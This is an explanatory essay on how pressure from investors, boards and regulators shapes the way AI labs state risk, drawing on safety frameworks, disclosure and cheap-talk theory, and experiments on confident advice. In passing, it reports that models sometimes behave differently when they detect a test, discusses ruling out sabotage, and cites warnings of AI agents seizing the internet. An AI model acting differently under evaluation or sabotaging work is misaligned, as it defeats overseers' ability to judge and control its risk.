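# How institutional demands for certainty shape the way AI labs communicate risk

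## What AI labs say about risk, and who asks them for firm answers

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They often make public statements about how dangerous their models are, how well their safeguards work and how soon stronger models will come. Much of the evidence behind these statements is weak. Tests for dangerous abilities are new, models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur.

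People who read labs' statements about risk often have to act on them even when the statements are uncertain. Demand for certainty is pressure on a lab to give a firm answer instead of a range or "we do not know". It comes from audiences with power over the lab, such as its investors, its board or a regulator. This pressure may make labs sound surer than they have reason to be. It may also lead a lab that fears being wrong on the record to be vague or to warn of everything at once.

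### The documents and their readers

A lab's safety framework is its standing policy on danger. It lists the abilities the lab tests for and what the lab will do if it finds them. Capability thresholds are the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on the idea. So staff read a framework as instructions, while regulators read it as an account of what the company does to meet its legal duties. OpenAI gives that account in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. It keeps its older Preparedness Framework as its in-house policy.

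A lab publishes a system card with a particular model to report tests, safeguards and conclusions about risk. Customers use it to decide whether to adopt the model, and outside researchers read it to judge whether to believe the lab. Neither group has a say in the release, which has usually happened by the time they read the card. Labs can also add to a card after release. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra in early September and on September 29 added an appendix about always-on agents that run on the model.

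Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires a risk report every three to six months that covers its models as a group, including some that only employees use. For each threat, the report must state the risk that remains after safeguards. It must then give an overall risk level and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake that elects most of the board, normally receive the report after that decision. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

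OpenAI's board has a more direct role. It has a safety committee that can halt a release, and its chair testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). OpenAI also wants safety cases, a new kind of document that gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

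Investors are deciding whether to buy, and at what price. They get securities filings, in which a company must list "risk factors" to warn investors about what could harm the business and so its shareholders.

Interviews and essays have no required contents, and they reach voters, legislators, possible recruits, and the same investors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more willing to give numbers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September 2026 Amodei also warned that in six to 12 months AI could be capable of directing a swarm of agents able to seize the whole internet. *Risks spelled out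 for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) discusses that warning alongside the company's plan to sell shares.

### What a safety claim asserts

"The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is a measurement, but it becomes a different kind of claim when a lab uses it to say that the model is safe enough to release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind descriptive and the second normative, and sorts normative claims by subject. A lab may claim that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, that it falls on one side of a threshold, that safeguards are adequate, that testing was good enough to support a release, or that the remaining risk is low. A claim that a model does not reach a threshold, or does not have some dangerous property, is a rule-out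 claim. Rule-out claims deserve the most suspicion because they rely on treating a failure to find something as evidence that it is absent.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that outsiders can see less of the evidence for a claim as its stakes rise. The questions in an ordinary capability benchmark are often public, so anyone can rerun the test. But they rate the reproducibility of a statement like "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation" as near zero, because readers can't trace how the company reached that conclusion. The ratings are their own judgment, in a paper that argues for stricter rules at a leading AI conference. Part of their argument has firmer support from an independent transparency index, which gave the companies it covered an average of 40 points out of 100 in 2025.

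### Why the decisions call for a yes or a no

A lab has to decide whether to release a model even when its risk is uncertain. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to add safeguards before deploying a model unless residual risk is already within acceptable levels, and it has no separate category for models whose risk is unknown. Regulators must likewise decide whether to open a case against a company. Investors have more flexibility because a price can reflect doubt, but someone still has to settle on a single number. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the front page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still had blanks for the price range.

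A lab can make a yes-or-no decision while it is still uncertain, just as people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. To do so, it can settle in advance what it will do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has such a default. It has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, even with no direct evidence that they were. It applied the default to Astra in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It therefore expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

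OpenAI's earlier position lasted 25 days. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported more evidence and further tests, and said plainly that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards and repeated this finding in its *Safety overview* (2026). Here the firm answer was an admission of danger, so pressure for firm answers is distinct from pressure for reassurance, even if the two often occur together.

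Acting on a default has a drawback, which Anthropic described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its February 2026 announcement of a rewritten framework. The company wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It had put safeguards in place as a precaution, but its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. The employee who led the rewrite published a personal post the same day, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and called the problem a "grey zone" in which the lab can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Anthropic entered that zone in May 2025, over help with chemical and biological weapons, and by the post's account was still in it more than nine months later, after paying for a large randomized trial. This uncertainty gives anyone who has to persuade a legislature a reason to overstate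 the risk, and anyone who has to ship a product a reason to understate it.

### Confidence, precision and calibration

Confidence is how sure a speaker claims or appears to be. Precision is how narrow a statement is. A single number is more precise than a range, and easier to get wrong. Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A forecaster who often says "90%" is well calibrated if about nine in ten of those forecasts come true.

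Suppose a lab requires stronger safeguards if novices with the model's help complete some dangerous laboratory task more than 10% of the time. The lab runs 20 trials and all 20 fail. But a model exactly at the threshold would still produce 20 straight failures about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Someone who began by treating every success rate from zero to 100% as equally likely would now see roughly an 11% chance that the model is above the threshold (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). The true figure could be higher, because the trials may not have shown everything the model can do. OpenAI's governance framework accounts for this by treating a one-time test of ability as a lower bound.

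The lab could write, "The model does not reach the threshold." This is a precise factual claim with no stated uncertainty, so one good outside study that found a higher success rate would prove it wrong. A lab that made ten such claims on evidence this thin should expect about one to be wrong. Giving a narrower answer than the evidence allows is called overprecision.

It could instead write, "We put the chance that the model is over the threshold at 5% to 20%." This fits the evidence, and no single outcome can refute it. A critic could only judge the lab over many similar statements, by checking whether 5% to 20% of the models turned out to be over the threshold. But the statement is more awkward for the lab, because if it releases the model and something goes wrong, it has already put in writing that it knew of the risk.

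The lab could instead write, "We tested the model rigorously and are confident in its safety." This statement expresses high confidence with almost no precision, and a reader who wanted a firm answer may well feel they have one. But it gives no threshold or rate, so nothing that happens later can count against it, and calibration does not apply.

Real statements are less clear-cut. Amodei's 10% to 25% looks like an honest range, but if the event happened, nobody would be left to check it. The warning about the next six to 12 months can be publicly proven wrong because it has a deadline, although the words "could be capable" make that somewhat harder.

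### Four explanations

If a lab sounds surer than its evidence, the obvious explanation is that it is responding to incentives, because money, customers and official trust go to whoever sounds certain. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have economic and reputational incentives to underplay the risks of products already in use. Its evidence is lawsuits and the topics of 1,178 research papers, which do not directly show that any company shaded a statement. Incentives can also favor alarm. The State of AI, a small news site, has argued that talk of extinction long helped Anthropic stand out from competitors. The incentive explanation would be stronger if a lab, on the same evidence, spoke more firmly to people who reward firmness than to people who do not, or if it grew surer before a fundraising round without new results.

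Labs may simply believe what they say. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the odds above 10% within the decade. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported the same estimate from an Anthropic researcher. Private messages that match the public statements would be evidence of sincerity, as would a costly act such as holding back a profitable model. But sincere people can still report distorted results if pressure affects the assessment itself. The leader of Anthropic's policy rewrite wrote that risk assessment inside the company felt subject to "distortive pressure" while staff prepared for the old policy's stricter requirements.

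A third possibility is that confident people are more likely to end up running labs, even if nobody exaggerates or is rewarded for saying particular things. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and people who doubt that it will work, or that they can do it safely, rarely try to raise the money. If this is right, leaders should have been certain before they took the job and should sound about as certain to every audience, and a lab's tone should shift when its leader changes.

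Legal risk discourages firm answers. Shareholders may sue a company that says too little about a danger, so its lawyers add warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's filing contained 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Legal risk can also keep companies silent, because releasing data on how deployed systems behave may expose them to liability, as Strauss and colleagues note. One sign of this legal pressure is a claim that loses its number or gains many qualifications when it moves from an interview to a document that someone can sue over.

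If rewards or legal risk shape what a lab says, its message should change with the audience, becoming firmer in response to rewards and more hedged in response to legal risk. If its leaders sincerely believe what they say, or were selected for their confidence, the message should stay the same across audiences. New evidence should help distinguish these last two explanations, because a sincere and open-minded speaker would change the message in response, while a temperamentally certain one would not. In practice, the explanations are rarely easy to separate. Amodei gives the public a range of 10% to 25%, while the prospectus, as Nolan quotes it, warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is true at any probability above zero. Legal caution would explain the difference, but so would a wish to look like a normal company to investors, which is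 how Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

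## Theory: why an audience that wants certainty gets it

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for firm conclusions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. He studies what data can establish under assumptions that most people would accept, which is usually a range. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he recalls that when he presented early results of this kind in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist who brought him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

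In both stories the audience has power over the speaker, as Congress does over the federal statistical agencies. Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that these agencies defended their figures more than was reasonable, because Congress had threatened their budgets when it suspected that the figures were not fully accurate. Manski calls the temptation to overclaim a "lure", and concedes that the evidence for it is mostly offhand remarks like Hausman's. Some institutions resist the temptation. The Bank of England publishes its growth forecasts as fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes, and the UN's climate panel takes care to quantify its uncertainty.

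### Six ways to overclaim

Manski lists six practices that contribute to incredible certitude. One is conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept as true, although it may not be. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for a bill's effect on the deficit. In 2017 the office predicted that a health care bill would save $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range.

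Dueling certitudes are contradictory predictions that follow from different assumptions. In the 1990s one research institute found that treating drug users reduced cocaine consumption far more cheaply than any effort to cut supply. Another found that disrupting supply near its source worked at least as well as treatment. A National Research Council committee concluded that neither study was a persuasive basis for policy.

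Conflating science and advocacy means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion settled in advance. Wishful extrapolation means using untenable assumptions to apply a finding to a new setting. A lab would do this if it took a model's good behavior in a few thousand tests as proof that it would behave well with millions of users. Illogical certitude comes from errors of reasoning, such as treating "we found no evidence of sabotage" as "the model does not sabotage". Media overreach is premature or exaggerated reporting. Manski (2026) repeats the list unchanged in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*.

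### A firm answer to a different question

Researchers who cannot give a credible answer to the question that matters sometimes answer a different one. Manski calls this sacrificing relevance for certitude, and treats it separately from the six practices. For example, a trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure and cholesterol instead of heart attacks. The result can be accurate, but it becomes incredible certitude when readers, or the researchers themselves, take it as a finding about heart attacks.

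An AI lab is in a similar position when a regulator asks how likely it is that someone will use a model to start an epidemic. Nobody knows how to estimate that well. But the lab can test the model on virology questions and report, for example, that it scored 62% against a threshold of 70%. To get from the score to the risk, a reader would need to know whether the test covers the skills that matter, how much the model helps people who lack them, and how many people would try. If the lab reports only the score and calls the risk low, it has made assumptions about all three without stating them.

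The choice of statistic can mislead in the same way. Manski criticizes medical researchers for reporting relative risk, the ratio of two groups' chances of illness, when public health depends on the difference between those chances. For example, a model might double a novice's chance of completing some dangerous procedure. Over 100,000 attempts, that would produce 1,000 extra successes if the chance rose from 1% to 2%, but only one if it rose from 0.001% to 0.002%.

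Even a probability can be too precise. An online tool from the US National Cancer Institute gives a woman's chance of developing breast cancer as a single figure. One set of medical guidelines recommends routine screening if her five-year risk is below 1.7% and preventive treatment if it is higher. The research article behind the tool gave illustrative margins of error, which were much wider for some women than for others, but the tool leaves them out. A lab's test results could lose their margins of error in the same way between the technical report and the one-line conclusion that a board reads.

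### Three defenses of false certainty

Manski considers and rejects three reasons why false certainty might be good for society. He sets aside private motives, such as a researcher's wish for attention or funding, because they give the public no reason to encourage the practice. His argument therefore does not weaken the incentive explanation of labs' behavior.

Manski finds little support for the psychological defense, which is that people cannot cope with uncertainty. Clinical psychologists recognize an intolerance of uncertainty, but they link it to an anxiety disorder that affects roughly 3% to 7% of people at some point in their lives. In experiments on overconfidence, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but they seldom claim to be 100% sure. These findings are a good answer to the claim that people need false certainty, but a weaker answer to Hausman, because a client who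 copes well with a range may still hire the consultant who offers a single number.

Another defense is that false certainty makes decisions easier, because the decision maker can pick one possible state of the world and act as if it were true. Manski objects that anyone who does this has no reason to pay for more information or to hedge. A board that regards "the model is below the threshold" as settled will not fund another month of tests or see any point in trying the model on a few customers first.

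Manski grants that the effort the shortcut saves sometimes outweighs the harm from worse decisions, and he works out when. Suppose every outcome is scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best), α is the probability that the assumed state is the true one, and *d* is the gap, in that state, between the scores of the best action and the runner-up. A full analysis can then improve on the shortcut by at most (1 − α) − α*d*, or by nothing if this is negative. If the effort of the analysis, measured on the same scale, exceeds that amount, the analysis isn't worth doing.

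Suppose a board is 95% sure that a model is safe. If it is safe, releasing it now scores 1 and delaying it scores 0.99, because a month's lost sales matter little on a scale with a catastrophe at the bottom. Analysis could raise the expected score by up to 0.05 − 0.0095, or about 0.04, which is roughly four times the expected loss from the delay. The shortcut is therefore hard to justify when a rare mistake would be disastrous.

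The last defense is that a shared assumption, even a doubtful one, helps people act together. Manski accepts this for accounting. The government cannot distribute money among the states without agreeing on one population figure for each, although everybody knows the census contains errors. Capability thresholds serve a similar purpose, since staff and regulators need to agree on when stronger safeguards apply. But accountants can use an estimate without pretending it is exact, and US accounting standards call for them to label it as an estimate and explain its limits. Manski wants the Congressional Budget Office to do the same, for instance by publishing a low and a high figure beside its official one. A lab could also make a yes-or-no decision and publish the range of estimates behind it.

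### When silence should count as bad news

A lab can also mislead by leaving things out. Around 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller should end up revealing everything, including bad news, if it can prove its claims at no cost and buyers know it has the information.

Smith explains the argument with student grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student can either show an employer an official transcript or stay silent. If only students above 3.8 show theirs, the silent students average 2.9, so the employer assumes that each of them has a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now gains by showing a transcript. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 show theirs as well. This process, which economists call unraveling,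 continues until the employer assumes that any silent student is the worst in the class.

The unraveling argument also applies to vague statements. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, describes a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 a share and announces "at least $1". Skeptical investors assume the lowest figure that would make the statement true, so the manager gains nothing by being vague. A regulator who reasoned this way would read "the risk is no more than moderate" as "moderate", and would assume that a test result reported without a margin of error has a wide one. *Voluntary Precision Disclosure and Endogenous Market Feedback*, which models managers who choose whether to reveal how precise their information is, supports part of this reasoning because it treats a disclosure of high precision as a sign of the manager's confidence.

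In practice, much stays hidden, and the theory gives two main reasons. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if disclosure has a drawback of its own. Suppose showing a transcript hurts a student as much as losing 0.3 grade points. Then everyone below 2.6 stays silent. They average 2.3, which is also what a student with 2.6 would be left with after disclosing. For a lab, the drawback may be that details of a dangerous ability would help attackers, or that details of a training method would help competitors. These are respectable reasons for silence, but a lab can also use them to justify withholding an embarrassing result.

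The other reason is that the audience may not know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Similarly, if one student in five has no transcript and cannot prove it, students with averages below about 2.62 can withhold theirs and hide among them. As the share of students without transcripts grows, more of the others can hide.

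Dye's argument implies that a lab with a bad result benefits if outsiders are unsure whether it ran the test. Requiring labs to list every test they ran, even without the results, would remove much of this uncertainty. But a rule that made them publish every result might backfire, because a lab that feared a bad result could choose not to run the test.

Smith notes that managers reveal bad news more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's admission about Astra's hacking abilities may be an example. Verrecchia warns that results in this literature are "highly sensitive to specific modeling assumptions". The models are more useful for explaining why a lab might stay silent than for predicting whether a particular lab will.

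### Claims that nobody can check

A student in Smith's example can withhold a transcript but cannot forge one. Many statements about AI risk have no such safeguard against falsehood. When a lab writes that it is confident in its safeguards, readers have no official record of its confidence to check the claim against. Economists call statements cheap talk when the speaker can make them freely and the audience cannot verify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two extremes of a continuum. A lab's test scores are closer to verifiable disclosure, while its overall judgments of risk are closer to cheap talk.

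Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced the founding model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something a receiver does not, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They found that the sender reports only which of several broad ranges the truth falls into.

For example, suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A regulator wants its response to match the true risk, while the lab wants the regulator to respond as if the risk were ten points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, the lab would subtract ten points from each one, so the regulator cannot believe them. The lab can credibly convey only whether the risk is below or above 70%. A regulator who hears "below" will assume the average of that range, 35%, and one who hears "above" will assume 85%. If the true figure is exactly 70%, the lab would like the regulator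 to assume 60%, which is equally far from 35% and 85%, so the lab gains nothing by lying. If the lab wanted the regulator to assume a risk 25 points too low, no message would be credible.

When a regulator insists on an exact number that it can't check, and the lab has a stake in the answer, the lab will give one that is no more informative than "high" or "low" would have been.

When a speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth is, talk conveys nothing, according to a game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. If a lab would seek approval for its model at any level of risk, its assurances should not affect the regulator's decision. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally works well. Verrecchia's survey covers two things that can make talk more credible. One is repeated dealing, which gives a speaker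 a reputation to lose, although a reputation for accuracy about catastrophes is hard to build when none has happened. The other is a second audience that responds differently. A lab that exaggerates its model's abilities may impress investors but attract regulators, and playing those abilities down may calm regulators but lose investors.

In the standard versions of these models, the audience understands the speaker's motives and discounts the speaker's claims accordingly. If real audiences always did this, a lab would gain nothing from false confidence. Experiments on confident advisors test whether they do.

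### How checking can make a lab vague

Suppose a lab overstates its confidence in a safety claim and gains a benefit *B*, such as more sales or faster approval. The claim is wrong with probability *p*. If it is wrong, outsiders expose the error with probability *q*, and the lab then loses *L*. The expected penalty is *p* × *q* × *L*, so the lab gains on average from overstating its confidence when *B* is greater than that.

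Suppose *B* is 10, *L* is 100 and *p* is 0.2. The expected penalty is then 20*q*, which is less than *B* when *q* is below 0.5. So the lab gains on average by making a claim that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, as long as outsiders would catch fewer than half of such errors.

The lab could instead say that it takes safety seriously and has tested the model carefully. This vague reassurance earns only 4, but nobody can prove it wrong, and a court might well dismiss it as puffery, meaning praise too vague to count as a statement of fact. The lab could also give a calibrated answer by admitting a 20% chance that its conclusion is wrong. Suppose this earns 3, because readers find it unsettling, and carries no penalty. The table shows the lab's expected payoff from each statement.

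| Chance that outsiders expose an error (*q*) | Confident claim | Vague reassurance | Calibrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 4 | 3 |

Once *q* passes 0.3, the vague reassurance is the lab's best choice, and the calibrated answer isn't the best choice at any value of *q*. Stronger checking has stopped the lab from overclaiming, but the public learns no more about the risk than before. To get a calibrated answer, the audience has to change what it rewards. If it treated vagueness as bad news, so that a vague answer earned the lab only 1, the calibrated answer would be the best choice once *q* passed 0.35.

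Checking still helps here because it makes the remaining confident claims more reliable. If outsiders exposed every error, a lab with a 5% chance of being wrong would expect to earn 5 from a confident claim and would still make it. A lab with more than a 6% chance of being wrong would do better to be vague.

*L* is what the lab loses, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so no fine can match the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

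### Warnings that rivals distrust

A lab that says its technology is dangerous can also have trouble being believed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that the labs have given such warnings for years while their business has grown enormously. It also quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent saying that the country cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A competitor who hears a warning has to consider whether the danger is real or the lab just wants others to slow down.

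*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studies this suspicion. It models two competing labs, each with an early warning system whose evidence the other cannot see. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is even after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The other result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence generally by sharing only the evidence that makes a danger look severe. The pressure on labs in this model therefore differs from the pressure Manski describes. Hausman's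 client wanted a firm answer and would reward it, while a rival lab has reason to treat an especially firm warning as a tactic.

Related models suggest that credible evidence would not be enough by itself. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the observation that leading AI companies seem willing to slow down only if their rivals do too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" in January 2026 when asked whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on trust, which is roughly how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. With low trust, disaster is certain. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to ruin (passage quoted in Import AI, 2026). With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

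*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about warnings. In its model, even a limited disaster does little to slow a winner-takes-all race, because it raises the labs' estimates of the danger without reducing the advantage of deploying first. A disaster slows the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making labs liable for the harm they cause.

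All three papers are theoretical, and none measures how real labs respond to warnings. The ICML paper's practical recommendation is that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. This condition is hard to meet for the most important warnings, which often come from tests on unreleased models that no competitor can run. A lab that shared enough detail to be believed might also help its rivals catch up.

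## Experiments: how people respond to confident and to uncertain statements

Psychologists have tested whether audiences discount a speaker's claims, mostly by giving people advice from speakers who sound more or less sure. People may rely on the confidence heuristic, which means taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. A speaker would then gain by sounding as sure as possible. The calibration hypothesis is that people reward confidence only when the speaker turns out to be right, so overconfidence backfires once people learn of the errors.

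Price and Stone (2004), who named the confidence heuristic, showed people two advisors who predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. Both advisors were right 18 times out of 24, but people preferred the one who claimed 15 percentage points more confidence. Tenney and colleagues used eyewitness testimony and found that a mistake damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that the results differed because the witnesses' accuracy was easier to check than the stock advisors'.

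### When people can check, and when they can't

In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. They spread each guess over ten-pound bands, so someone torn between two bands could put 50% on each. An advisor who had supposedly seen each stranger's whole body then named one band and said how confident they were, and participants could revise their guess. Better guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

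Each participant had one fictional advisor. Confident advisors claimed to be about 95% sure, and unsure advisors about 30%. Some of each kind were right about all of the first five photographs, and the others were wrong about all five. Participants saw the true weight after each photograph.

Among advisors who were right, the confident ones scored 4.00 out of 5 for credibility and the unsure ones 3.67. Among those who were wrong, the confident ones scored lower, at 2.23, than the unsure ones, at 2.84. Participants had good reason to judge the confident ones more harshly for being wrong. A well-calibrated advisor who claims 30% confidence will miss five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), while one who claims 95% will do so less than once in three million times.

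Sah and colleagues also measured how far people moved from their own guess toward the advisor's. People moved 84% of the way when the advisor had been accurate and 54% when the advisor had not. The advisor's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved.

The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could check the advice. Some learned for free how accurate each piece of advice was, and their responses mostly followed the earlier pattern. Others never learned, and they moved 93% of the way toward a confident advisor and 60% toward an unsure one, whether or not the advisor was right. People can doubt a speaker and still follow the advice if they have no better information. This group gave confident, accurate advisors 3.54 for credibility, compared with 4.41 from people who could see that the advice was right, yet they followed the advice just as closely.

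People in the last group could spend one lottery ticket to check the next piece of advice, when the most they could win on a photograph was two. Confident advisors again had more influence, with people moving 77% of the way toward their advice, compared with 54% for unsure advisors. They were also checked less: 35% of the people they advised bought at least one check, compared with 53% of those with an unsure advisor. Among people who never bought a check, the gap in influence was wider, at 83% against 42%. But people chose whether to buy checks, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

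AI labs make all these kinds of claims. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test whether it finds software flaws as well as the lab said, and anyone can see whether a prediction with a deadline came true. Rule-out claims are more like the advice that people had to pay to check. An outside group can sometimes repeat a test of a model's biology skills, but it needs access, specialists and money. Study 2 suggests that the group may be less inclined to try if the lab sounds sure. Confidence therefore seems to lower the chance that outsiders will expose a lab's errors, which would give the lab more incentive to overclaim.

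Claims about catastrophe most resemble the condition with no feedback. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, a lab that called the risk negligible would look right in 19 years out of 20.

### An unsure manner and an uncertain forecast

An advisor who claims 30% confidence gives an uncertain answer and also sounds poorly informed. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 people, that separated the uncertainty of the advice from the advisor's apparent lack of knowledge. In many of them, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, with advice based on betting markets. Some advisors stated flatly who would win, some gave a probability or a range, and some began with "I am not sure but".

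Participants thought less of advisors who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave ranges. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the results at length, adds that people rated "a 57% chance" of a win above a flat prediction of one. They rated a percentage presented as the advisor's own confidence as highly as the flat prediction, but rated "probably" lower, although it means much the same thing. When money depended on their own predictions, people followed uncertain advice as often as certain advice.

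The last two studies bear on Jerry Hausman's remark that a client needs a point. When participants had to choose between an advisor who made flat predictions and one who gave approximate percentages, more than 80% chose the one who gave percentages. This is evidence against the idea that clients will hire whoever offers false certainty. But the studies don't perfectly match the situation Hausman described, because an advisor who gives a team a 57% chance has still picked a winner.

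These results seem to conflict with those of Sah and colleagues, whose unsure advisors also gave percentages and had less influence. The size of the percentages may explain the difference. Gaertig and Simmons found that people liked uncertain advice more when it came with a higher probability, and 30% is low. A lab may therefore lose little influence by saying that it is 90% sure its safeguards will hold, and much more by saying 40%.

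Gaertig and Simmons reported 12 more studies, with 17,615 people, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023). Participants made a prediction, saw an advisor's prediction, and in most of the studies chose which one to submit for a cash bonus. In one study, a statistical model's best guess was that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Some participants also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Across the ten studies on sports, adding such an interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advisor's prediction. The effect was positive in nine of the ten studies and statistically significant in five.

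The interval helped whether or not people had seen the advisor's past record. It also helped when the advice was partly or wholly random, so a range can make advice seem more credible than it should. Gaertig and Simmons took their intervals from past data, betting odds and published models. A lab that estimates the risk of a catastrophe has nothing comparable. If it gave an invented range of "5% to 20%", it might look more careful than a lab that admitted it was guessing.

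If false certainty gains so little, advisors may be misjudging their audience. But Gaertig and Simmons cite research, some of it by Van Zant, suggesting that advisors sometimes overclaim on purpose, partly because of how they want to appear. Van Zant found that advisors overclaimed even when their audience punished them for it. Labs may overclaim for similar reasons. If so, they might continue after investors and regulators stopped rewarding it, and stricter checking would change their behavior less than one would expect from the gains and losses alone.

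### Numerical ranges and vague hedges

Other experiments have tested statements from institutions. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

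Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague sentence like the one about unemployment. A second study asked 2,309 people in the UK about daily deaths.

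The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw the figure alone. The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. Psychologists call a group difference in these units Cohen's *d*, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 64% of the time.

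| Figure | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: vague hedge | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: vague hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistics and other facts, four experiments pooled | −0.15 | −0.55 | not significant | −0.21 |
| COVID-19 hospital rate, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | not significant | −0.09 |
| COVID-19 deaths, UK | not significant | −0.25 | not significant | not significant |

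Giving a numerical range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and did not measurably reduce their trust in the people behind it, while a vague hedge reduced trust more. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because readers should rely less on a figure when they learn it is uncertain.

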